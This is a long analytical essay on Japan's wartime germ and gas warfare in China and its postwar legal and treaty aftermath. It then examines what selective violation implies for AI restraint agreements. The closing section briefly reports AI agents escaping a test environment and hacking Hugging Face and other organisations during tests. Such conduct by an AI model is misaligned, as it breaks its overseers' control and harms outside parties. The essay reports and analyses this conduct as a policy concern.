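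The charges had a weak legal basis. The court applied a secret decree of April 1943 that prescribed hanging for German, Italian, Romanian, Hungarian and Finnish "fascist villains" who had murdered Soviet civilians or prisoners. The decree did not mention the Japanese, as three senior officials admitted to Stalin in November 1949 when they proposed using it by analogy. Neither the defendants nor their lawyers knew its contents. Because the decree protected Soviet citizens, the prosecution had an interest in finding Soviet citizens among the dead. One witness, Iijima, said he had sent about forty from a Japanese camp to Unit 731. Polunina suspects that the investigators blurred the line between Soviet citizens and Russians who had long lived in Manchuria.

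The sentences were light by Soviet standards, and the surviving prisoners went home by 1956. The Soviet Union had abolished the death penalty in 1947 and restored it for grave crimes against the state on 12 January 1950, two weeks after the trial. Polunina argues that officials hurried the trial to keep the men alive, and that the light sentences were a reward for information about germ weapons. Her case is circumstantial, and she concedes that the dates prove little, since Soviet courts in those years executed people for acts committed while the death penalty did not exist. But a month before the trial opened, the officials planning it had proposed terms of ten to twenty-five years, so the judges cannot have decided the penalties freely.

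If she is right, both superpowers gave up punishing the experts in exchange for data, and the Soviet Union got much less because it had captured fewer of them. This would also explain the delay, since Polunina thinks Moscow kept quiet for as long as it hoped the Americans would share what Ishii had told them. She adds that Soviet prosecutors seemed reluctant to raise the subject at the Tokyo Trial, but they did offer witnesses in 1946, and Tavenner turned them down. Holding a trial on behalf of Chinese victims was also an easy way to show goodwill to a new ally. Stalin's government ordered the Khabarovsk trial on 8 October 1949, a week after the Communists proclaimed the People's Republic of China, and the two states signed an alliance the following February.

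Moscow published the proceedings of the Khabarovsk trial in several languages in 1950. On 1 February it asked the United States, Britain and China to help try Emperor Hirohito, Ishii and three other officers before a special international court, without success. A few British newspapers mentioned the trial briefly, and only the communist *Daily Worker* covered it at length. American papers treated it as a way to distract attention from the Japanese prisoners the Soviet Union still held. An American intelligence report called the proceedings a "legalistic burlesque". A spokesman for MacArthur's headquarters, which had paid Ishii's colleagues for their data less than three years earlier, said that a "full investigation" had found no evidence that Japan had used germ weapons.

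Later documents have confirmed the trial's central findings, most clearly about the attack on Ningbo. Western governments had fair grounds to distrust the trial, because no foreign observers were present and the verdict was settled in advance. But the historian Boris Iudin, whom Polunina cites, points out that the evidence was far more detailed than that in Stalin's show trials of the 1930s and much harder to invent.

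The evidence for some other claims is still weak. Nobody has confirmed Iijima's figure of forty Soviet victims. The prosecutor Lev Smirnov's boast that the Red Army had saved the world from germ warfare looks like propaganda, because the Japanese General Staff had lost faith in germ weapons in 1942.

In 1952 China and North Korea accused the United States of dropping infected insects from aircraft with Ishii's help. Their evidence relied heavily on confessions by captured American airmen, who withdrew them after their release. The accusation was more believable than this evidence justified because Washington had protected Ishii and was hiding it.

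### The slow admission in Japan

From the 1980s, Japanese historians found much of the evidence the Tokyo court had never seen, including Imoto's diary and Kaneko's papers. Japanese physicians also began to examine their own profession. According to Yang and Wang, they founded a society for research on Japanese medicine during the war in 2000, and scholars abroad have since published nearly a hundred articles on Unit 731 in journals of medicine and bioethics.

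The government moved much more slowly. School textbooks left out Unit 731 for decades, and officials refused to acknowledge that it had existed until the early 1990s, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Belatedly, Japan admits use of germ warfare*. The 2002 headline attributed the admission to Japan as a whole, although only a court had made it.

That court was the Tokyo District Court, where 180 Chinese survivors and relatives of the dead sued the Japanese government in 1997 and 1999, each asking for an apology and 10 million yen. On 27 August 2002 the judges found that the army had waged germ warfare in China and harmed civilians there. The Japan Times' *Ruling recognizes Unit 731 used germ warfare in China* (2002) called this the first such finding by a Japanese court. According to Japan Press Weekly's *Court says Japanese Army waged germ warfare*, the judges also found that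 the army had acted on an order from Imperial Headquarters. This finding concerned the attacks, not the experiments, but it weakens Tavenner's case for refusing the Soviet witnesses in 1946.

The plaintiffs still lost. The presiding judge, Iwata Koji, called the attacks "cruel and inhumane" but said that international law had never let individuals sue a state for war damages. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that he also held that postwar treaties between Japan and China had already settled the matter. China's Communist government had given up its claim to reparations in 1972, when the two countries restored relations, although many of the plaintiffs' relatives had died in areas the Nationalists governed during the war. The ruling left nobody able to claim, because the victims had no right to sue and China had renounced its claim.

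The Tokyo High Court rejected the appeal on 19 July 2005, as The Japan Times' *Ruling upheld nixing redress over Unit 731 germ warfare* (2005) reported. It also upheld the finding that Japan had carried out germ warfare, which, according to The Namibian's *Japan court rejects germ warfare compensation*, the government had never officially acknowledged. Wang Xuan, a victim's niece, said, "It's not a verdict of justice." The Supreme Court rejected the final appeal in May 2007.

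After the 2002 ruling the plaintiffs' chief lawyer, Tsuchiya Koken, predicted that bureaucrats and politicians could never again deny what had happened. He was too hopeful. The government had won the suit, so the court's findings of fact did not oblige it to say anything. Tokuda (2020), in *Japan's lack of accountability for conducting research on deadly pathogens*, a short article by a Japanese physician, states that the government had still not formally recognised the unit's conduct and that medical students learned no ethics from it. In 2025 the government's position was that it had found no evidence of experiments on Chinese prisoners. This is not quite a denial, and it lets officials avoid contradicting the courts, but it is hard to take seriously when two courts have found that the wider programme took place and a staff officer's diary is in print.

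On the day of the High Court's decision, the Japanese government announced that it would clean up decaying chemical weapons in southern China that had injured three people the month before, according to The Independent. Japan had taken on a legal duty to do this by joining a treaty, but it had no comparable duty to the victims of the germ attacks.

### Treaties that went beyond a ban on use

The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but left states free to make and store them. Two later treaties closed this gap. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germ weapons, and leaves the ban on use to the Protocol. The Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an inquiry. A programme like Ishii's, which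 was disguised as a department for preventing epidemics, would still be hard to expose through this process.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in force since 1997, goes much further. Its members promise never to develop, make, store, transfer or use chemical weapons under any circumstances, even in retaliation for a chemical attack. A state without gas therefore no longer relies for protection on another state's threat to use it. The Convention also bans riot-control agents as a method of warfare, which would have settled the Japanese officers' argument about tear gas. It covers Red agents too, because it treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone uses it to harm people.

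Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their stocks, destroy them and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) reports that OPCW staff had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile by July 2023. Only four states remain outside the treaty. Inspectors made 200 visits to chemical plants in 39 countries during 2025.

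Declared stockpiles do not include weapons that a state hides. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and hid much of its programme, and the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that 19 of 26 questions about its declaration are still open. In January 2026 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. They could name the force responsible because member states had given them that task for Syria in 2018. Elsewhere, members must decide case by case whether to create such a team. In Ukraine, OPCW laboratories have confirmed a tear gas in samples from the battlefield, but nobody has asked the organisation to establish formally who used it. Its staff cannot open an inquiry into the allegations from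 Sudan on their own initiative.

In 1938 Wellington Koo wanted neutral observers, but the League left the matter to embassies. A victim that belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention can now get experts and laboratory tests on request. The Convention also provides for practical protection. By March 2026 donors had given 8.2 million euros to a fund for Ukraine that has paid for detection equipment, and the OPCW has trained Ukrainians to respond to attacks and collect samples. China had no such help in 1937. Governments still decide whether to blame an attacker and punish it.

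### The weapons Japan left behind

Japanese forces buried or dumped gas munitions across China in 1945. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to destroy chemical weapons it abandoned on another member's territory and to provide the necessary money, experts and equipment. In a July 1999 memorandum, Japan accepted this duty and China agreed to let the work take place on its soil.

Nobody knows how many of the abandoned weapons there are. Older official estimates ranged from about 700,000 (Japanese) to two million (Chinese). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has mentioned finds at more than 120 places in 18 provinces, and Chinese state media now report more than 200. The ministry also puts casualties since the war at over 2,000, based on "incomplete statistics".

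The count of recovered items is much more reliable because OPCW staff check it. The OPCW (2024) reported totals after a visit to the sites in September 2024, and Japan (2026) reported its own to the OPCW's Executive Council in March 2026. The latest total is an OPCW figure reported by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026).

| Date | Items declared or recovered | Items destroyed | Source |
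|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | over 127,000 | over 105,000 | OPCW |
| 17 October 2025 | 170,762 | 133,659 | OPCW |
| 31 January 2026 | 174,417 | 149,378 | OPCW |
| End of February 2026 | 183,133 | 149,378 | Japan |
| 31 August 2026 | 191,124 | not given | Global Times |

Japan had destroyed about 82 per cent of the declared items by the end of February 2026. But the number of known items has been rising by roughly 2,700 a month since September 2024, while the number destroyed rose by roughly 2,600 a month up to February 2026, so destruction has only roughly kept pace with discovery. At most 41,746 recovered items were awaiting destruction at the end of August 2026. Destroying that many at the recent rate would take sixteen months, until the end of 2027, even if no more were found.

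### Four missed deadlines

The Convention originally required Japan to finish destroying its abandoned weapons by 2007. Japan missed that deadline and later ones in 2012, 2016 and 2022, according to a Global Times article on an OPCW visit to the sites in September 2026. The current plan, which the OPCW (2026) lists as adopted by its Executive Council on 4 October 2022, runs until 2027. Japan clearly failed to meet its original obligation, but it has been working to a schedule that the treaty's governing body approved.

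In March 2026 China (2026) told the Council that it had made enormous concessions and that Japan had repeatedly betrayed its goodwill. Chinese officials say Japan spends too little, has not disclosed where the weapons are, and avoids discussing contaminated soil and water. Global Times reports that workers still find many shells by chance and have to handle them as emergencies.

Japan told the same Council meeting that it had been making continuous efforts, and cited its figures as proof. The two governments had already submitted rival papers, and China used its right of reply after Japan spoke. The OPCW has been less critical of Japan than China has. In November 2025 its then director-general, Fernando Arias, commended both countries' commitment, though in March he insisted that nobody could call the destruction of chemical weapons finished until the last of these abandoned weapons was gone.

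The fall in Japan's spending is the strongest part of China's case. The Gansu provincial government's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* cites Japan's own progress report as showing that spending on the project fell by 6.8 per cent in 2025. Chinese sources say that the 2026 budget was a further 22 per cent lower. If the two figures measure the same thing, Japan was spending about 27 per cent less than in 2024, while discoveries were rising and the deadline was approaching. There could be an innocent reason for the fall, such as the completion of a costly plant, but Japan would need to give one.

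China's charge that Japan is withholding burial sites is harder to judge. The Japanese government ordered its records burned in August 1945, so it may not have a list to hand over. In that case, Japan would be to blame for not knowing where the weapons are, but it would not be hiding the sites now. Chinese officials also blame the delay on a distorted view of history, which no inspector could test. Rusted shells, underwater dumps and scattered burials would slow the cleanup whatever the Japanese government's view of history.

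The work is dangerous as well as slow. On 26 May 2026 shells ruptured during an operation in Jilin province, and toxic agents contaminated the arms of two Japanese workers. Anadolu (2026), the Turkish state news agency, carried both governments' accounts. China's spokeswoman said that Chinese staff had given the men first aid and taken them to hospital, and that the men flew home on 29 May. Japan's chief cabinet secretary confirmed the injuries, said that they were not life-threatening and promised to continue the work safely. The accounts agree on every important point, unlike the two governments' statements at The Hague.

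The dispute came up again at the annual conference of the Convention's members in November 2026. According to Global Times (2026), the Chinese delegation held a meeting on the subject on 25 November, and more than 100 representatives from over 40 countries attended. Shen Bo, a Chinese diplomat, warned that Japan was likely to miss a fifth deadline and asked for more staff, better technology and accurate information about burial sites. Vladimir Tarabrin of Russia said the clean-up was "not a matter of Japan's goodwill" but a legal and moral obligation.

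The Chinese foreign ministry later said that the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, had joined others in calling the weapons the greatest practical impediment to a world free of chemical arms. The Chinese press quoted her directly in milder terms: "This is a difficult task, but one that must be accomplished." The Chinese reports include no Japanese reply, so they are good evidence of what China demanded but not of how other delegations judged the dispute.

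According to Global Times, which names no one, some people in Japan claim that the army handed its gas over to the Chinese and did not abandon it. This is not the Japanese government's position, and the 1999 memorandum contradicts it.

### The archives of 2025–2026

Several Chinese institutions have released new material on the germ and gas units, most of it through the museum on the site of Unit 731 in Harbin. Nearly all accounts of this material come from the state press, which mixes the documents' contents with curators' interpretations. The documents are useful, but usually for narrower points than the headlines suggest.

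The files on Unit 731's branch at Hailar, near the Soviet border, are probably the most solid. Xinhua's *New evidence reaffirms Japan's germ warfare crimes in China* (2026) describes 185 pages of forms that veterans filled in after the war for Japan's health ministry. The forms give the names, ranks, duties and later whereabouts of 156 men. Soviet forces captured 145 of them, or 93 per cent, whereas most of the Pingfan staff escaped. Four of the men stood trial at Khabarovsk between April and September 1950, which shows that Soviet prosecutions continued after the public trial. Xinhua does not give the charges or the verdicts.

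The museum's researcher Jin Shicheng also notes that the army recruited men under the names of ordinary infantry units, trained them for three months at Pingfan and then sent them to Hailar. He concludes that the army did this to hide the unit's crimes. He may be right, since the doctors at Beiyinhe had used false names. But the forms, as Xinhua describes them, record only how the men got to Hailar and would not by themselves prove that anyone there experimented on a prisoner.

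At the same time, the museum released a 2016 interview with Tanizaki Hitoshi, a medic from the same branch. He said that one section bred bacteria and another tested the toxicity of water sources. He also said that the branch burned its buildings during the retreat, and that a chemical unit based near Qiqihar buried large numbers of gas shells. He was an eyewitness at the branch, but his account of the shells may be hearsay, because Qiqihar is several hundred kilometres from Hailar and Xinhua does not report that he saw the burials. The interview was recorded seventy-one years after the events.

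In November 2026 the museum showed three items on gas. One is a refill canister for a portable gas sprayer, with a plate giving its maker, serial number and date, July 1938. It proves that a Japanese company made such equipment that year, but not where anyone used it, because the museum collected the canister in Japan. A report on winter exercises from December 1938 shows that army engineers had studied gas in extreme cold, which points to preparation for war with the Soviet Union more than to attacks in central China.

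The third item is a set of 1942 teaching notes for gas trainees. It records animal experiments and injuries to people from mustard gas and lewisite. The injured people could have been prisoners, Japanese test subjects, battle casualties or victims of factory accidents, and only the notes' own description of the cases could show which. Jin argues that what the army called protective training prepared men to attack, but he relies on postwar testimony from another book.

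According to Global Times, Chinese researchers have also found evidence of anthrax weapons research in soil near the main building at Pingfan, and traces of cholera toxin genes in the skulls of 41 people buried at Nanjing. Anthrax can survive in ordinary soil wherever infected animals have died, so the strength of the soil evidence depends on whether the strain matches one the unit used. Cholera genes in a skull show that the person was infected, but not whether Japanese forces were responsible, because cholera also spread naturally in the city.

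The most useful find may be the records of Unit 516, a chemical warfare unit. Jin says that a team of about seventy men from the unit had to transport, bury and abandon gas weapons before the main force withdrew. If the records explicitly describe this task, they show that the army buried its gas deliberately, and they undermine the claim that it handed the weapons over. So far, only Jin's summary is public. He hopes the men's details will lead to burial sites, which the two governments could check together by digging.

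## What selective violation would do to an AI agreement, 2025–2026

Japan and China were able to argue over buried gas shells at The Hague in November 2026 because both belong to a treaty with inspectors, deadlines and a governing council. No AI restraint agreement had any of these. That month governments were still debating whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The two leading AI powers had agreed to keep talking and, by one side's account, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

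### What governments had agreed by November 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China discussed AI in their regular trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue, and Beijing confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council called it AI, but the texts otherwise nearly match. The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but neither promised to refrain from anything.

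Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which operations count as major (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

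Even if both leaders fully kept this understanding, it would not protect any third country, because an officer could approve an AI-run attack on a small state without violating it. The word "major" also leaves room for small operations, the most likely kind against a weak opponent. Japanese officers used a similar gap when they insisted that Red agents were not poison gas. This comparison is an inference, and neither government has said how it interprets "major."

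Negotiators have worked much longer on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human control. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its seventh review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Before it met, Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the CCW decides by consensus (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Under a compromise, government experts have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

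Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Max Tegmark, in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), called the result an "empty agreement" and urged states to take the issue elsewhere. Nakamitsu is right that a binding treaty remains possible, but the governments that blocked it in 2026 can block it again in 2028, and the compromise gives them no reason to change their minds.

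American AI companies have also made promises. After public calls for a slower pace, including the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Because the companies made their promise to an American president, a foreign victim would have nobody to complain to if they broke it.

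### Three proposals and the states they leave out

The most discussed deterrence proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that the major powers are already close to a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those fail, with attacks on data centres. They also want governments to track advanced chips and guard powerful models so that terrorists cannot get them.

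In this scheme, a rival's attempt to get far ahead provokes sabotage. A strong state that used an ordinary AI system to shut down a small neighbour's hospitals would not be making such an attempt, so nobody would have to respond. VOA reported that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay of 22 November 2026 that it is hard to imagine people controlling a system a thousand times smarter than they are. That warning also concerns what states might build rather than whom they might attack.

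*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The coalition would check compliance by tracking chips and how they are used. Members could act to stop a dangerous project anywhere, including in states that had not joined. Existing, safer AI applications would remain available.

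The draft therefore treats non-members mainly as possible violators. It gives them little protection as possible victims, because an attack using a permitted system would break no limit on training. If members ever used force to stop a project, they could also do so much more easily in a small country than in China or the United States. Both points are inferences from the draft's structure.

Smaller governments had more say in the third proposal. On 21 September 2026, more than twenty political leaders, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want companies to test advanced models before release and give independent evaluators real access, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments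 when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The call is not binding and does not define the thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

This proposal comes closest of the three to helping a weak victim. Its signatories want countries in every region to have scientific expertise and trusted ways of evaluating models, so that a small state would not have to rely on a great power to tell it what had happened. They do not say who would act on the findings.

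### Limits on use and limits on training

A limit on use forbids doing certain things to others, such as releasing weapons that pick their own human targets or sending AI agents to break into a power company. A state can break such a limit against one country while keeping it towards all the others, as Japan did with gas in China. The countries it spares lose nothing immediately and may have good reasons to stay friendly with it.

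A limit on training forbids making a dangerous system in the first place. If the system might escape its developers' control, or give its owner a decisive lead over every rival, the violator cannot confine the danger to a weak neighbour. A strong rival would also be at risk, so it has its own reason to punish the breach. Smaller states know that they would share the danger. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country supported the leaders' call because the risks cross borders (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

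The main inference from the Japanese case for AI is that selective violation threatens limits on use much more than limits on training, though there are exceptions. A rival will punish a forbidden training run only if it believes the system is dangerous. If it thinks the system is merely powerful, it will probably try to build one too. Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which is an argument for racing.

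Some forbidden systems would also threaten only some countries. Suppose a government trained a model to find weaknesses in the old industrial equipment that poor countries still use. The training would break the rule, but rich states would have little to fear from the model. The breach would resemble a gas attack on an army without masks.

Strong states can also enforce a training limit selectively. They could destroy a data centre in a weak country at little risk, but attacking each other's might start a war. A weak state could then face strict enforcement of the training limit while the limit on use goes unenforced.

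### Two strong states and a weak one

Suppose states A and B are strong, state C is weak, and all three have promised not to use AI to attack one another's power grids. As in the Pacific war, a state breaks the promise when its gain g from doing so is larger than q × L, where q is the chance of punishment and L is the loss the punishment would cause. The numbers in this example are invented, and the conclusions are inferred from them.

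| What A considers | Gain to A | Expected punishment | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack B | 10 | 60% × 100 = 60 | Holds back |
| Attack C, and B ignores it | 2 | 10% × 5 = 0.5 | Attacks |
| Attack C, with a 1% chance that B fully retaliates | 2 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | Attacks |
| Attack C, with a 3% chance that B fully retaliates | 2 | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 | Holds back |

A small chance of retaliation by B would protect C, so C's safety depends on whether B would retaliate. Suppose a full confrontation with A would leave B worse off by 60, including the loss of its own truce with A. The attack on C does B no direct harm, but it changes B's view of A. Before the attack, B thought A was equally likely to keep its promises on principle or only when breaking them brought no advantage. A principled state would not have attacked C, so B now knows that A is calculating.

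B is no less safe today, because attacking B would still leave the attacker worse off. B would be in danger only if it lost the ability to retaliate. Suppose B puts the chance of that at 20 per cent over the next ten years, and that it would lose 200 if it were then attacked. B's expected loss was 50% × 20% × 200 = 20 before the attack on C, and is 20% × 200 = 40 after it.

B has therefore lost 20 from the attack on C, much less than the 60 it would lose in a confrontation. B will protest, stay in the pact and spend more on its own ability to retaliate. Something like this happened in the 1940s, when the United States knew that Japan was using gas in China and built up its own gas arsenal, but never used it on China's behalf.

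The pact between A and B breaks down when the attack on C shows that B is in danger too. If the method that shut down C's grid would also work on B's, B might raise its estimate of the probability that it will lose the ability to retaliate. If that estimate rose above 40 per cent, the added expected loss would exceed 60, and B would have its own reason to confront A.

C has to decide whether to stay in the agreement. Suppose each attack costs it 20, and membership brings benefits worth 6 a year, such as access to advanced models and chips. C could instead spend 5 a year on its own cyber forces, which would make most attacks unprofitable and cut its yearly loss from attacks to 2.

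| Yearly chance of an attack on an unarmed C | Stay, unarmed | Stay and arm | Leave and arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2 | −1 | −7 |
| 50% | −4 | −1 | −7 |
| 80% | −10 | −1 | −7 |

If the agreement bans only the use of AI attacks, as the Geneva Protocol banned only the use of gas, C can arm without leaving, and should do so once the chance of attack rises above 35 per cent. If the agreement also bans having the means of attack, C must either stay unarmed or leave. It should then stay until the chance of attack passes 65 per cent, accepting attacks that it could have deterred. C might arm in secret, but A and B could easily punish a weak member for cheating. A stricter rule can therefore leave a weak member worse off if the strong members break it and nobody protects the victim.

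China never faced this choice, because it had no industry that could make poison gas, and it stayed in the Geneva Protocol. Landmines are a better test. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. They had lost faith in a rule that denied them a weapon their strongest neighbour could use, even though Russia had not yet attacked any of them.

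### Pledges to protect weaker members

Roosevelt's promise to retaliate for gas attacks on China failed partly because it was vague. A better pledge, with its terms set before the first breach, would specify a start date, a minimum scale and a way of counting attacks, but it would still need to be believable.

In the three-state case, a threat of full retaliation fails if A thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that B means it, but a smaller threat can work better. Suppose B promises a response that would make A lose 10 and B only 5. If B doesn't respond, it loses 20 through added danger, so responding is worthwhile if it recovers even a third of that loss. This gives A reason to take the threat seriously. If A expects B to respond to 40 per cent of proven attacks, and B can prove half of them, A's expected loss is 0.5 + 50% × 40% × 10 = 2.5. This is more than its gain of 2, so it holds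 back.

The United States might use its control over advanced chips for such a response, but it has already used much of that control to compete with China over AI. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Washington can no longer threaten to impose restrictions that are already in place. Bessent also said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may still buy with a licence, because it is trying to build its own. A threat to stop those sales would therefore put little pressure on Beijing. A protector that wants to use chips to deter attacks on weaker states has to keep selling some to the potential attacker, which conflicts with trying to win the AI race.

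Help with defence is more dependable, as masks would have been in China. Governments could secure weaker members' power grids and hospital networks in advance.

### Investigators who need no permission

An AI agreement would need neutral investigators like those China asked the League for in 1938 and never got. In the three-state case, if B could prove only one attack in four, A's expected loss would fall to 1.5 and A would attack again. Better investigation can therefore change A's decision even if B is no more willing to respond.

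The US–China incident channel will not do this job, because it connects the two governments most able to attack others, and neither has to tell a third country what it learns. The UN institution proposed in September could do better if a victim could call in its investigators without a vote. Under a consensus rule like the CCW's, the accused state could block an inquiry into itself. Procedural disagreements also prevented the November conference from reviewing how states were implementing the rules they had already accepted, which disappointed Nakamitsu.

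Investigators would need access to records as well as the right to visit. Japan burned its files in August 1945, and a developer can delete an AI system's logs much faster. A useful treaty would require companies and armies to store these logs with a neutral body, though few armies would agree to hand over records of their cyber operations.

Proof does not guarantee a response, as China found after 1942. Investigation is necessary for every other remedy but is weak on its own.

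### Universal membership

Members of an AI agreement should owe the same restraint to everyone, including states that have not joined. The Geneva Protocol, by contrast, bound its parties only towards each other.

Such a clause would remove an excuse but would not stop a determined violator. Italy broke the Protocol against a fellow member, and Syria kept using gas after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both governments attacked people who could not retaliate with gas.

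Wide membership also tends to weaken a treaty's text. In October 2026 a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, which the ICRC says 163 states supported. The next month, a few military powers blocked those negotiations in the CCW. Tegmark wants the majority to go ahead in another forum. Campaigners did this with landmines in the 1990s and got a strong treaty that the United States, Russia and China never joined. Such a treaty may make a weapon disreputable even among states outside it, but it mostly restrains weak states. For autonomous weapons, a narrower rule that the great powers agree to follow towards every country would probably protect small countries better than a full ban that binds only small countries. Supporters of a ban could fairly reply that the great powers have not offered such a rule.

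### No immunity in exchange for data or models

A future violator may hope for the kind of bargain that Unit 731's scientists got, which was immunity in exchange for their data. Its engineers might have a forbidden model, or data from tests on people in a country that could not object, and the winning side would want either. Members of an AI agreement could promise in advance never to make such a trade.

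A plain promise would probably have failed in 1947. American officials wanted exclusive data badly enough to overlook the kind of crimes for which an American court was trying German doctors, and a government under such pressure would find an exception to its promise.

The rule needs to make the bargain worthless to the government that offers it. Members could agree to hand any captured model or data to a joint body, which would destroy it or keep it where no single government can use it. Washington made its deal with Ishii to get exclusive knowledge, and it would have had less reason to do so if it had to give that knowledge up. This has a practical advantage for AI, because investigators who seize a trained model can study the file without its developers' cooperation, whereas most of what Ishii knew was in his and his colleagues' heads. The engineers would still know some of the methods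 for making the next model, so governments would still be tempted to bargain with them.

One serious objection is that investigators may need engineers to explain a dangerous system before it does more harm, and people who face prison may refuse to talk. Courts could reduce sentences for open cooperation, as ordinary criminal courts do. A public trial would still establish what happened, which a secret promise of immunity prevents.

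None of the three proposals described above includes such a rule. It is the easiest remedy to adopt now, because no government yet has a violator's data to give up.

### Is partial restraint better than none?

People who favour an agreement between the great powers can reply that it would be worth having even if it protected no one else. The Second World War supports this view. Mutual fear kept gas from American and Japanese cities, and a gas war between the great powers might have killed millions, including people in China. In the three-state case, the truce greatly benefits A and B, and C would gain nothing from its collapse.

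The reply is right for the strong states, but for weak states it depends on what they give up. When the chance of attack is 80 per cent, C's yearly balance is −10 inside an agreement that disarms it and −7 outside. Partial restraint between A and B is still better for C than none, but C should not join on those terms. The great powers should therefore not ask weaker states to give up their means of defence unless they also offer protection that would survive a breach. They can limit their own training runs without asking anything of C, because the danger from those runs would reach C anyway.

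A partial agreement may also give governments an excuse not to act if it comes to look complete. When Britain was asked in 1938 to warn Tokyo about gas, it cited a League resolution that accused nobody. A government that hears of an AI-run attack on a small country may likewise cite the Shenzhen understanding and say the matter is already being dealt with.

### Limits of the comparison with gas

Gas was easier to recognise than an AI-run attack is likely to be. Germ warfare is a closer comparison, because a plague could always have been natural. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times. The state where the developer is based may not have ordered such an incident. If other states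 treat every one as an attack, an accident could destroy the agreement, but if they excuse every one, a violator will call its attacks accidents.

The deterrence model is less reliable for AI because an attack could happen much faster. Japan had months to consider what American bombers might do, and the Americans would have needed time to ship gas to the Pacific. An AI-run attack might disable a country's networks in hours, before its government had decided how to respond. If it could also disable the means of retaliation, even strong countries would lose their protection. In the example, A attacks B once it thinks B's chance of retaliating has fallen below 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether AI will make such an attack possible. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war are still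 lacking.

The Japanese army owned its gas factory and germ laboratories, and orders from Tokyo could recall the munitions. By contrast, private companies build most of the strongest AI systems. They sell access abroad, compete with one another and can move staff and computing power between countries. A government may therefore be unable to keep a promise of restraint, or it may break the promise deliberately and blame a company.

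Private ownership of AI also allows a form of pressure that gas did not. A weak country may run its schools, tax office and hospitals on a foreign company's models. If that company's government orders the company to cut off service, the country suffers as it might from an attack, yet no rule on weapons or training forbids the order. An agreement that covered only attacks would not cover it either. A rule against such cutoffs would resemble trade law more than the law of war, and the history of gas is no guide to writing one.
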